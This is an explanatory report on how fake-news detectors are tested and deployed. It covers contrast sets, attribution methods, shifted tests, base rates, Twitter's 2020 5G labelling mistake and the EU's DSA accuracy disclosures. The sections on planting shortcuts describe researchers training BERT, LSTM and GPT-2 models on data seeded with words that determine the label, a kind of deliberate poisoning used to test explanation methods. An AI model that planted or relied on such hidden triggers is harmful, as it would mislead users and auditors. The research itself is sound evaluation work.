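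*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) develops truth-changing edits into a general method. Experts make small changes to items from an existing test, usually changing the correct answer. An item and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model's consistency is the share of sets in which it gets every item right. This measure penalizes shortcuts. A detector that gives both headlines in a true-false pair the same label always gets one right, so its accuracy is 50% but its consistency is zero.

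"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" presents contrast sets for ten datasets, none of them about fake news. When BERT judged whether film reviews were positive, its accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones, and it got both the original and edited versions right in 77.8% of the sets. On a task about pairs of photographs, another model's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.1%, and it got every item right in 30.1% of the sets. People did almost equally well on the original and edited reviews (94.3% and 93.9%), so the edited reviews were not simply harder.

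People would not do so well on edited headlines, because the headlines don't contain the actual result of the vote. If a text classifier fails on edits that change whether a headline is true, the failure shows what the classifier doesn't check, but it doesn't show that a better text classifier would have passed.

An early test of this kind used Fakebox, a detector that checks whether an article is written like real news. Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, edited real articles that Fakebox had accepted. When they replaced every "Walmart" with "Apple" in an article about Walmart, the score fell by 0.0073 on a scale from 0 to 1. Swapping who did what to whom didn't change the score. When they mixed two unrelated real articles that had scored 0.72 and 0.77, the result scored 0.86. The paper gives a few examples and no error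 rate, but the examples clearly show that Fakebox ignored these facts.

That experiment covered only edits that changed the facts. *Decoupling Consistency and Conflict across MLLM Layers for Fake News Detection* (2026) also includes edits that keep the meaning, for detectors that compare a text with an image. The researchers took the images from 100 real news items and, with help from GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote an accurate description of each. For each description, they then made four versions that contradicted the image, four with small edits that kept the meaning, and one paraphrase. Their detector flagged more of the contradictions than a fine-tuned model did, and neither system flagged any of the accurate descriptions, harmless edits or paraphrases. Without the harmless edits and paraphrases, a detector that flagged every edited text would have looked excellent. The test measures only whether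 a detector notices that a text doesn't match its image, so it doesn't show whether the detector can catch a false story with a matching image.

Edits meant to keep a text's facts unchanged also need checking, because rewriting can alter them. When people checked whether the rewrites by Wan and colleagues had kept their authenticity, average accuracy was 91.2%, so some rewrites may not have kept it. Rewriting can also alter several cues at once, as the style swap in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* did. Replacing a single word gives a result that is easier to interpret, but tests only that word.

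### What a highlighted word means

Paired edits can only test cues that someone has thought of. Attribution methods give every word a score, so they seem to avoid this problem, but what a score measures depends on the method.

A linear classifier adds up a contribution from each word, so the contributions can be read directly from the calculation. In "Video: Senate passes budget", "video" adds 3.00 to the total and "senate" subtracts 0.69. These contributions are exact, but a small weight doesn't always mean that a cue is unimportant, because training can divide the weight among words that tend to occur together.

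In a transformer, a type of neural network, attention weights are the proportions in which the model mixes information from different words when it updates the numbers that represent one of them. They show where the information came from in that update, but not whether it pushed the output towards "fake" or "real". After a few layers, the numbers for "senate" also contain information from other words, such as "video", so the word with the highest weight may not be the original source of the information. Mohseni and colleagues showed users a heatmap based on attention weights, so the coloured words did not necessarily drive the prediction.

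LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) can work without access to the detector's internals. LIME makes many copies of a text with random words missing and runs the detector on each. It then fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original. Each word's weight in this model is its attribution score.

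SHAP comes from a method for dividing a payout among the players in a game. It measures how much the output changes when a word joins the others, averaged over every order in which the words could join. For the example headline, only two words matter:

| Words present | Probability of "fake" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| "Senate" only | 0.33 |
| "Video" only | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.91 |

Adding "video" first raises the score by 0.45, from 0.50 to 0.95. Adding it after "senate" raises the score by 0.58, from 0.33 to 0.91. Its SHAP value is the average of these increases, 0.51. The SHAP value for "senate" is −0.10, and the two values add up to 0.41, the difference between the headline's score and the starting score of 0.50. LIME would give the same values here if it weighted all four versions equally.

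An article with 400 different words has far too many combinations of words to test, so both methods usually have to estimate. The results then depend on which altered copies the program tests and what it puts in place of a missing word. An article with half its words missing is also unlike anything in the training data, so the detector's output for it may be a poor guide to how it handles normal text. If an article contains both "video" and "watch", and either is enough to trigger the detector, a method that removes one word at a time would score both as zero because removing just one changes nothing.

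Methods that score each word's influence on a model's output can disagree badly. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares four methods on the same model's output for a sentence from a film review. One gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle.

Agreement between explanation methods doesn't show that a detector is reliable. *Misinformation Detection using Large Language Models with Explainability* (2025) found that LIME and SHAP mostly agreed on the important words, and took this as support for the reliability of the detector's decisions. But one of the words that SHAP weighted heavily was "hoax". If both methods are accurate about that word, the detector relies on a cue.

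### Planting a shortcut

To find out whether an attribution method works, researchers need a model whose shortcut they already know. Bastings and colleagues created such models in four steps:

1. They took three collections of texts and added 20% more examples containing artificial words that determined the label.
2. They trained BERT and an LSTM on each enlarged collection.
3. They tested each model on texts where only the artificial words predicted the label. The models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models that had never seen the artificial words in training were right 50% of the time. The trained models must therefore have used the planted shortcut.
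4. They checked how often each attribution method ranked the planted words at the top.

The shortcut took three forms. In the simplest, a single word determined the label. In the second, a word determined the label only if a second word was also present. In the third, the label depended on the order of two words. The table shows results for long film reviews. A score of 1 means that the highest-ranked words were always the planted ones, and a score of 0.50 on a two-word shortcut typically means that the method found one of the two.

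| Method | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: word order | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

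The gradient measures how much the output would change if the numbers that represent a word changed slightly. "Gradient times input" multiplies the gradient by those numbers, and Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over many steps between a blank input and the actual text.

No method was best for both models. Gradient size worked extremely well for BERT but found only about half of the two-word shortcuts in the LSTM. How a method was calculated mattered as much as which method was chosen. A gradient has many components for each word, and taking their average instead of their overall size lowered the score on BERT's one-word shortcut from 0.99 to about 0.40. A heatmap labelled "gradient" could therefore be very reliable or nearly useless, depending on how the components were combined.

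The experiment did not include SHAP or attention, and each result comes from one training run. The planted shortcuts were simpler than most real cues because each was just one or two artificial words and, when complete, always predicted the label. The scores would probably be lower for a detector that relies on house style.

Planting a shortcut is a better test of an attribution method than asking whether its attributions look sensible, because a good explanation of a bad detector should highlight words that no sensible person would count as evidence. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a planted shortcut provides a known answer about what the model relies on, while words that people chose as evidence do not.

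Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a more natural cue, the names of actors. They edited film reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to tell the two kinds apart. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, but GPT-2 still learned to rely on them. Accuracy fell from 84% to 54% when the researchers put the "negative" actor into positive reviews, and from 70% to 33% when they put the "positive" actor into negative ones. These paired edits change the cue but keep the correct answer, so they show which words an attribution method should identify.

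LIME separated the planted names from random ones better than Integrated Gradients did. A new method from the same researchers did about as well as LIME on one measure and better on another. It multiplies attention by what the attended word contributes towards each label, so unlike attention alone, it shows which label the word supports. It needs only one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. When the researchers switched off the parts of the network that the method had identified, the average damage from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, which is good evidence that those parts were responsible for most of the shortcut. But they tested only one small model and one type of cue.

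*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies similar checks to features inside a model. The researchers insert a sentiment word into a sentence and record which features respond. They then switch off each feature to measure how much of the word's effect depends on it, and compare the results with SHAP's scores.

### SHAP and the names of news outlets

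Bašić and colleagues tested SHAP on a real source shortcut. Their model was a logistic regression trained on the 2019 edition of NELA-GT, so they could read its weights directly. They calculated SHAP values for every article, averaged the absolute values for each word or phrase, and compared this ranking with the ranking by weight.

SHAP's list and the list ranked by the classifier's own weights never overlapped by more than 59%, and beyond the top 46 the overlap stayed between 35% and 40%. SHAP's top 50 left out nearly all the outlet names in the classifier's top 50, including "ap", "breitbart" and "cnn", and ranked "tass" 30th instead of third. Of the 32 entries found only in SHAP's top 50, 20 consisted of function words such as "in" and "the", although "the" ranked 6,557th by weight.

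The two rankings, by weight and by average SHAP value, measure different things, which weakens Bašić and colleagues' conclusion that SHAP might not be suitable for text. A weight shows how strongly a word counts when it occurs, while an average SHAP value also depends on how often the word occurs and how much its feature value varies. If SHAP treats words as independent, a word's SHAP value in a linear classifier is its weight times the difference between its feature value in the article and its average feature value.

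Suppose an outlet's name has a weight of 5 and a value of 0.1 in the 1% of articles where it occurs. Its average contribution is about 0.01. A function word with a weight of 0.5, whose value is always 0.1 above or below its average, has an average contribution of 0.05. SHAP therefore correctly ranks the function word above the outlet's name, although the function word's weight is ten times smaller.

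The same formula may explain another result the researchers call impossible, in which a word counted towards "reliable" in one article and "unreliable" in another. A word that normally points to "unreliable" gets a negative value in an article that uses it less than average. Some of the disagreement may still come from errors in SHAP's estimates, but the comparison can't show how much.

Either way, a developer who looked only at the average SHAP ranking would have missed most of the outlet names. Looking at SHAP values only in articles that contain "breitbart" would test that cue more fairly, but the developer would first have to suspect it.

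### Cues that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with images by training networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They, too, established reliance by editing the input. They counted a network as relying on a cue only if adding the cue to other images changed more than 85% of its outputs to the associated label.

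Attribution methods could find the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for, but were less effective for the blur. They also sometimes highlighted a cue in networks that didn't use it. In an experiment with 200 people, no type of explanation helped participants detect a shortcut they hadn't been told about. When participants knew the possible cues, only an explanation based on named concepts helped, and only for visible cues.

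*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. The image results may also not carry over to text, where a reader can easily spot a suspicious name. But house style is more like the blur than the tag. Verma's deletion test showed that the difference between the classes in ISOT was spread over thousands of words, so no highlighted word would reveal it.

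### New publishers and new topics

A shifted test, which uses data that differs from the training data, can be run without knowing which cue the detector relies on. If accuracy is lower on new publishers than on a random split of the articles, the detector probably relied on something specific to the publishers in its training data. For a fair comparison, both splits should have the same amount of training data and the same balance of labels.

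Results should also be reported separately for each label. On new publishers, Bašić and colleagues' DistilBERT was about one percentage point more accurate than their logistic regression, but only because it correctly accepted more of the reliable articles. It caught 65% of the unreliable articles, down from 91% on the random split, while logistic regression caught 72%. A platform that wanted to find unreliable articles would therefore have done better with logistic regression.

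Neither new publishers nor new topics remove every cue, so a tester needs to hold out publishers and topics separately, and then together.

| Test | What a good result can rule out | What may still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the truth, keep the cue | That the detector ignored the edited words | A learned weight for those words, or a memorised fact |
| Change the cue, keep the truth | Strong dependence on that cue in those texts | A different cue |
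| Attribution | Very little, unless the method has found planted shortcuts in a similar model | A cue spread over many words |
| New publishers | That the score depended mainly on recognising known publishers | A style that unreliable publishers share |
| New topics | That the score depended mainly on familiar names and subjects | House style |

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power". They can show that a model is wrong near a particular example, but can't confirm that it is right on all the examples near it, because nobody can label every possible edit. A detector that fails on 3% of pairs would still have about a 5% chance of passing 100 randomly chosen pairs. Passing them also wouldn't show how the detector handles kinds of edit that the tester left out.

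A detector could even pass every test in the table by using a rule that doesn't measure truth. For example, it might search the web and flag any claim that most of the results contradict. Its verdict would change when "passes" became "rejects", because news reports would give the result of the vote. The word "video" wouldn't affect the verdict, and the detector would work on new publishers and topics. But it would have failed to flag the false story about a Chinese cargo plane flying to Iran, because that story filled the search results. To catch this shortcut, a tester would need claims that they know are false but that most of the coverage repeats.

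## What this means for deployment

On 26 June 2020, Twitter put the label "Get the facts about COVID-19" on many posts that had nothing to do with the disease but had a few words in common, including "oxygen" and "frequency". Twitter had recently begun labelling posts that blamed 5G mobile networks for the pandemic, so the label linked to a page titled "No, 5G isn't causing coronavirus". Lange traces the words to a version of the 5G theory in which 5G is a "frequency" that sucks oxygen out of the air (*Twitter is now flagging the use of 'oxygen' and 'frequency'*).

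Users noticed within hours and began writing tweets to trigger the label for fun. The journalist Tim Pool wrote that he had been scuba diving and that the frequency of his breathing had used up too much oxygen, and the label appeared at once. Another user wrote that they had "started watching the Oxygen network with some frequency". Twitter also labelled a technology writer's complaint that moderation by algorithm lets companies "suck the oxygen out of efforts at reform".

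Twitter apologised for the confusion and admitted that not all the labelled posts had contained misleading claims about 5G. According to Fox Business' *Twitter apologizes for adding coronavirus fact-check labels to tweets that weren't misleading*, a spokesperson said the company had prioritised labelling such claims by algorithm because they were spreading worldwide. Twitter also told Vice that it preferred labelling too many posts to labelling too few. By about noon, Vice reported, the system had stopped labelling every joke, but it was also missing posts that did look like conspiracy theories.

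News reports differ on which words triggered the label. Lange and Fox Business name "oxygen" and "frequency", Vice names "5G" and "oxygen", and Gizmodo (2020) lists all three. Pool's post didn't mention 5G, so that word can't have been necessary. Gizmodo also reprints a joke about streaming the Oxygen channel over 5G, which doesn't contain "frequency". Perhaps several combinations triggered the label, or Twitter changed the rule during the morning. Vice also found the label on posts that interacted with labelled ones, which would mislead anyone trying to infer the rule from the labelled posts.

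Twitter had not confirmed why its system picked these posts when Gizmodo reported on them, so it is unclear whether the system was a keyword filter or a learned classifier. It could have been either, since a classifier trained on 5G conspiracy posts might well have given "oxygen" and "frequency" large weights. The jokes kept those words and changed everything else, which is decent evidence that the words were enough to trigger a label. But people had little reason to share posts that got no label, so we can't tell from the jokes what else the system used.

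The label provided information without marking any post as false, but Fox Business called it a fact-check label and Vice called it a misinformation warning.

### When fakes are rare

Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real stories, which is close to what Verma's linear classifier did on new subjects. The table shows the results for 100,000 stories.

| Base rate | Fakes flagged | Real stories flagged | Precision |
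|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |

The detector is 95% accurate in every row. Developers who test on a balanced collection will get the result in the bottom row, but a platform may get one closer to the top row. In the working system where Zhu and colleagues tested their remedy, 2.4% of the posts were fake. At that base rate, about 32% of the posts this detector flagged would be fake.

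To reach 95% precision when only 1% of stories are fake, the detector can wrongly flag only about 50 of the 99,000 real stories. That is a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, a hundredth of the rate in the example.

A shortcut also concentrates false alarms on certain kinds of real stories, whereas the arithmetic above is based on an even spread. If a tenth of the real stories were celebrity gossip and the detector had learned to treat celebrity names as a sign of fake news, all 4,950 false alarms could fall on those 9,900 stories. Half of the true gossip stories would then be flagged and no other real news would be, but the average false-alarm rate would still be 5%. Language models made errors of this kind in the tests described earlier, wrongly rejecting true entertainment stories more often than hard news, and reliable right-leaning outlets more often than other reliable ones.

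Aïmeur, Brassard and Sallami warn in *Too Focused on Accuracy to Notice the Fallout* that a system which associates certain writing styles with fakes may suppress legitimate voices. They also point out that missing a rare kind of fake, such as false medical news, can do serious harm while barely affecting a detector's score. Adding a second detector trained on the same data provides little protection, because it will probably make the same mistakes.

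### How people respond to wrong verdicts

False alarms would matter less if readers ignored them. In Tafur and Sarkar's experiment, 40 people each judged 40 short articles, half of them fake. For 20 of the articles, they also saw the verdict of a simulated detector, which was right on 14 and wrong on 6.

| What participants saw | Correct on fake articles | Correct on real articles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
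| No verdict | 63.0% | 58.0% | 60.5% |
| Correct verdict | 85.7% | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| Wrong verdict | 50.8% | 34.2% | 42.5% |
| All verdicts combined | 75.3% | 60.8% | 68.0% |

The detector raised participants' average accuracy by 7.5 points, even though it was wrong 30% of the time. But participants agreed with 57.8% of its wrong verdicts, and four of them followed it every time. Tafur and Sarkar conclude that no warning may be better than an incorrect one.

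Whether the average gain would hold on a platform depends on the base rate, the share of articles that are fake. Platforms usually mark only suspected fakes, so the relevant results are those for articles labeled "fake". Correct "fake" labels raised readers' accuracy by 22.7 points, from 63.0% to 85.7%, and wrong ones lowered it by 23.8 points, from 58.0% to 34.2%. If people reacted the same way elsewhere, flags would improve average accuracy only if more than about 51% of them were correct. The example detector would therefore raise average accuracy at a base rate of 50% and lower it at 1%.

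This is a rough guide from a small online experiment. The articles were only a headline and a paragraph long, and people might react differently in a feed where they expect few fakes. The experiment also counted every mistake equally, although believing a false medical claim may be much worse than doubting a true story about an actor.

Larger studies also find both benefits and harms. In an experiment by Epstein and colleagues with 1,473 participants, warnings from a hypothetical combination of AI and crowd ratings made people better at choosing true stories to share over false ones. Those warnings appeared only on false content, so the study measured only the effect of correct warnings. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* used a real language model that identified 90% of the false headlines. The model's fact-checks did not significantly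 improve people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labeled them false, and they believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain.

Tafur and Sarkar also review a study by Snijders and colleagues, in which people were less likely to accept an algorithm's advice about stories on which they felt confident. Readers may therefore defer most to a detector on unfamiliar subjects, but a subject that is new to the public is often absent from the detector's training data. Another study they review, by Pennycook and colleagues, found that when some fake headlines carried warnings, people rated the unmarked ones as more accurate. A detector that misses many fakes could therefore make those fakes more believable.

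### The case for imperfect detectors

People can't review everything on a large platform. The eight platforms studied in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) filed 630 million records of moderation decisions in the European Union during the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. Most of those decisions were not about fake news, but they give an idea of the volume.

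Speed also matters, because false stories can keep influencing people after a retraction, as Aïmeur and colleagues note. A classifier can score a post within seconds, while human alternatives are slow. On X (formerly Twitter), users can propose a Community Note to add context to a post, but the note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* cites two analyses, in which notes on X took an average of 26 hours and 65.7 hours to appear.

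A detector's speed is a strong reason to use one, but a weaker reason to let it issue verdicts. Speed is most valuable for stories that nobody has checked yet. These stories may also involve names and events absent from the training data, where the detector's scores are least reliable. A quick score is still useful if the platform uses it to decide what a reviewer should read next or to slow a post's spread for a few hours.

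### Matching the evidence to the harm

| Use | What a false alarm does | Who is likely to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking items for fact-checkers | Wastes some of a fact-checker's time | The fact-checker |
| Informational label | Puts an irrelevant or misleading label on a true post | The author and readers |
| Reduced reach | Keeps a true post from many of its readers | Possibly nobody |
| Removal | Takes a true post away from everyone | The author |

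Even a precision of 16% can be useful for ranking stories for fact-checkers to investigate. In the example with a 1% base rate, the 5,900 flagged stories include 950 fakes, while 5,900 stories picked at random would include about 59. The platform needs evidence that the detector beats simpler ways of choosing stories, such as user reports or view counts, on a recent sample of its own posts. Fact-checkers should know that a high score means a story resembles earlier fakes. Hiding the score while they investigate is probably best, since it might sway them as it swayed the participants in Tafur and Sarkar's study.

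The evidence a platform needs before using informational labels depends on their wording. A label that links to facts about 5G only needs a detector that recognises posts about 5G and the virus. Keywords can be a good way to find a topic, though Twitter's system failed even at this easier task. A label that calls a post "false" or "disputed" makes a claim about whether the post is true, so the platform should first have people check a sample of flagged posts from its own stream. By the calculation above, slightly more than half of them would have to be fake for the labels to do more good than harm, and the platform would need to check this separately for each major topic and language.

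The label should say why it appears, for example: "An automated system added this link because the post mentions 5G. Nobody has checked the post." This wording may lower trust, as the keyword heatmap may have done in the experiment by Mohseni and colleagues, but lower trust is appropriate if the system hasn't checked the post.

**Reduced reach.** An author whose post reaches fewer people may assume it was dull, so the company may not see a burst of jokes about a mistake and has to look for errors itself. Before using a detector to reduce reach, the company should measure false alarms on new topics and publishers, and report them by subject, genre, political leaning and language. A text classifier's score could justify slowing a fast-spreading post until a fact-checker reads it, as long as the restriction ends automatically if nobody does. Longer restrictions should depend on a person's verdict,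 as they did in Facebook's programme in 2018. The company should tell the author about the restriction, whether a program imposed it, and how to appeal.

A text-only detector should not remove posts for being false, however well it does on data unlike its training data, because it does not check the evidence. Software can remove copies of a post that a person has already judged false, since it only has to recognise the copy, but it can mistakenly remove posts that quote a rumour to debunk it. An evidence-based detector can help by finding documents, but a person should confirm that they contradict the claim. The notice to the author should identify the false claim and the evidence against it, rather than list suspicious words, so that the author has something specific to dispute.

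### Finding errors after release

Tests before release can't cover next month's news, and a name that appears mostly in fake stories one year can appear mostly in real ones the next. A platform therefore has to keep measuring the detector's accuracy after release, and appeals are an easy place to start.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) shows how appeals can prove that a system has missed its target. In its invented example, a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, removes 1,000,000 posts, and reverses 47,000 of those removals (4.7%) after appeals. The platform has missed its target even if every removal that nobody appealed was correct. This conclusion would fail only if more than 36.2% of the reversals did not correct real errors, for instance because the platform restored posts out of goodwill or received new evidence.

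A high number of reversals suggests that the system is making mistakes, but a low number doesn't necessarily mean that it is accurate. Few authors may have appealed, or reviewers may misapply the rules in the same way as the system. The paper, by researchers at Meta, is theoretical and includes no platform data.

They apply the check separately to each policy area, market and language, and a shortcut is a reason to divide removals by topic too. Suppose the platform had reversed only 20,000 removals, or 2%, and seemed to meet its target. If 8,000 of those reversals came from 40,000 removals of posts naming one politician, at least 20% of the removals in that group would be wrong. Because shortcut errors cluster, a table of reversals by topic or frequent word could reveal them quickly, and so could a sudden rise in the share of posts flagged for a given word, such as "oxygen". Users also need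 a way to appeal labels and reduced reach, because otherwise there will be no reversals of those decisions to count.

Authors appeal only when a detector flags their stories, so appeals don't reveal the fakes it missed. User reports reveal some of them. Fact-checkers can estimate how many others there are by reading a random sample of the stories that passed, but the sample has to be very large. In the example with a 1% base rate, the detector passes 94,100 stories, of which only 50 are fake, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 0.5 fakes on average.

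Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, propose a more efficient method in which a trained classifier sorts posts into groups and people examine more posts from the groups where violations seem likely. The estimate then weights each group by its true size. In a simulation, this reduced the work needed. For a fake-news detector, sorting the posts with a different kind of system would be wiser, because the detector gives low scores to the calm fakes it misses. Some of the sample must still come from the lowest-scoring group.

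Aïmeur and colleagues argue that when a platform finds that a story it had accepted is fake, it should tell the people who saw the story. The same reasoning applies to people who saw a true story with a false warning.

### What platforms do

When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025, its policy chief promised that Community Notes would appear "with no penalties attached", according to Engadget's *Meta is entering its post-truth era on Monday*. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* that Meta later confirmed to its Oversight Board, which reviews its policies, that a note doesn't reduce a post's reach or the money it earns. Under the old programme, rating a post false could reduce both.

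A wrong note does less damage than a wrong demotion, but few posts get a note. *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation* (Mündges, 2026), written on behalf of European fact-checkers, compares about 900 notes in the first six months in the United States with about 35 million fact-check labels on Facebook posts in the European Union over a similar period. This comparison exaggerates a real gap, because fact-checkers can't have examined 35 million posts one by one, and software presumably copied their verdicts to matching posts. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) gives a more direct measure: notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

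The algorithm that selects Community Notes looks for agreement between raters who usually disagree. It doesn't depend on keywords, but it doesn't check facts either. Jahangir describes a weakness that resembles a shortcut: the algorithm uses whichever division best explains the ratings, which might be how people feel about a popular footballer rather than a country's main political divide. The notes may also be about something other than truth, as Mantzarlis (2026) found in the American midterm elections of November 2026 in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*.

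Professional fact-checking continues elsewhere but may soon end. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta is testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement, and that the board wants Meta to keep both.

Automation remains common in content moderation overall. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok reported mostly fully automated decisions in late 2025, while X reported almost entirely manual ones. These records cover every kind of rule, from spam to nudity, so they don't show how often platforms use text classifiers to judge news.

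### What European law requires them to disclose

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires several disclosures about automated moderation. It covers both illegal content and content that breaks a platform's own rules, so it can apply to false stories that are legal.

When a platform restricts a post, it must give the affected user a statement of reasons that discloses any use of automated means. These statements also go into a public database. At least once a year, platforms must publish reports that give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated systems and describe any safeguards. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and give the accuracy figures by language.

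The law does not define accuracy, and Wei and colleagues warned that platforms could choose whichever measure made them look best. They argued for precision, which reflects wrongful removals and so bears on free speech, and recall, which reflects the violations a system misses. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) now calls for accuracy, precision and recall for each classifier, but its instructions specify these measures for automatically removed content. Labels and demotions are counted in their own columns. A count of labels doesn't show how many were wrong, so an episode like Twitter's could appear in such a report only as a high number of labels.

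The first reports in the new format cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures, some of which appear here:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.9600 | 0.5200 |
| TikTok | 0.9180 | 0.9760 | 0.9380 |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 |

YouTube's figures show why accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare. If all three figures describe the same set of posts, about 1.1% of the posts broke the rules, and the system caught 0.15% of those (its recall). A program that removed nothing would have had the same accuracy to four decimal places. The recall might be this low because it was calculated in an unusual way, rather than because the system hardly works. None of these figures is specific to fake news, and all of them come from the platforms'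 own calculations.

The European Commission expects the common format for transparency reports to make platforms easier to compare (*Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). That has only partly happened. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke their accuracy figures down by country instead of language, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language. X marked nearly all its statements of reasons as not automated, although it had acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their summary reports but marked no statements as fully automated. Users who rely on these statements may not learn how much of a decision was automated.

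The DSA also doesn't require platforms to announce an accuracy target in advance, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. Without one, outsiders can count the decisions reversed on appeal but have no published limit to compare that count with. A regulator could fix this by making platforms state, before each reporting period, the error rate they will accept in their automated decisions.
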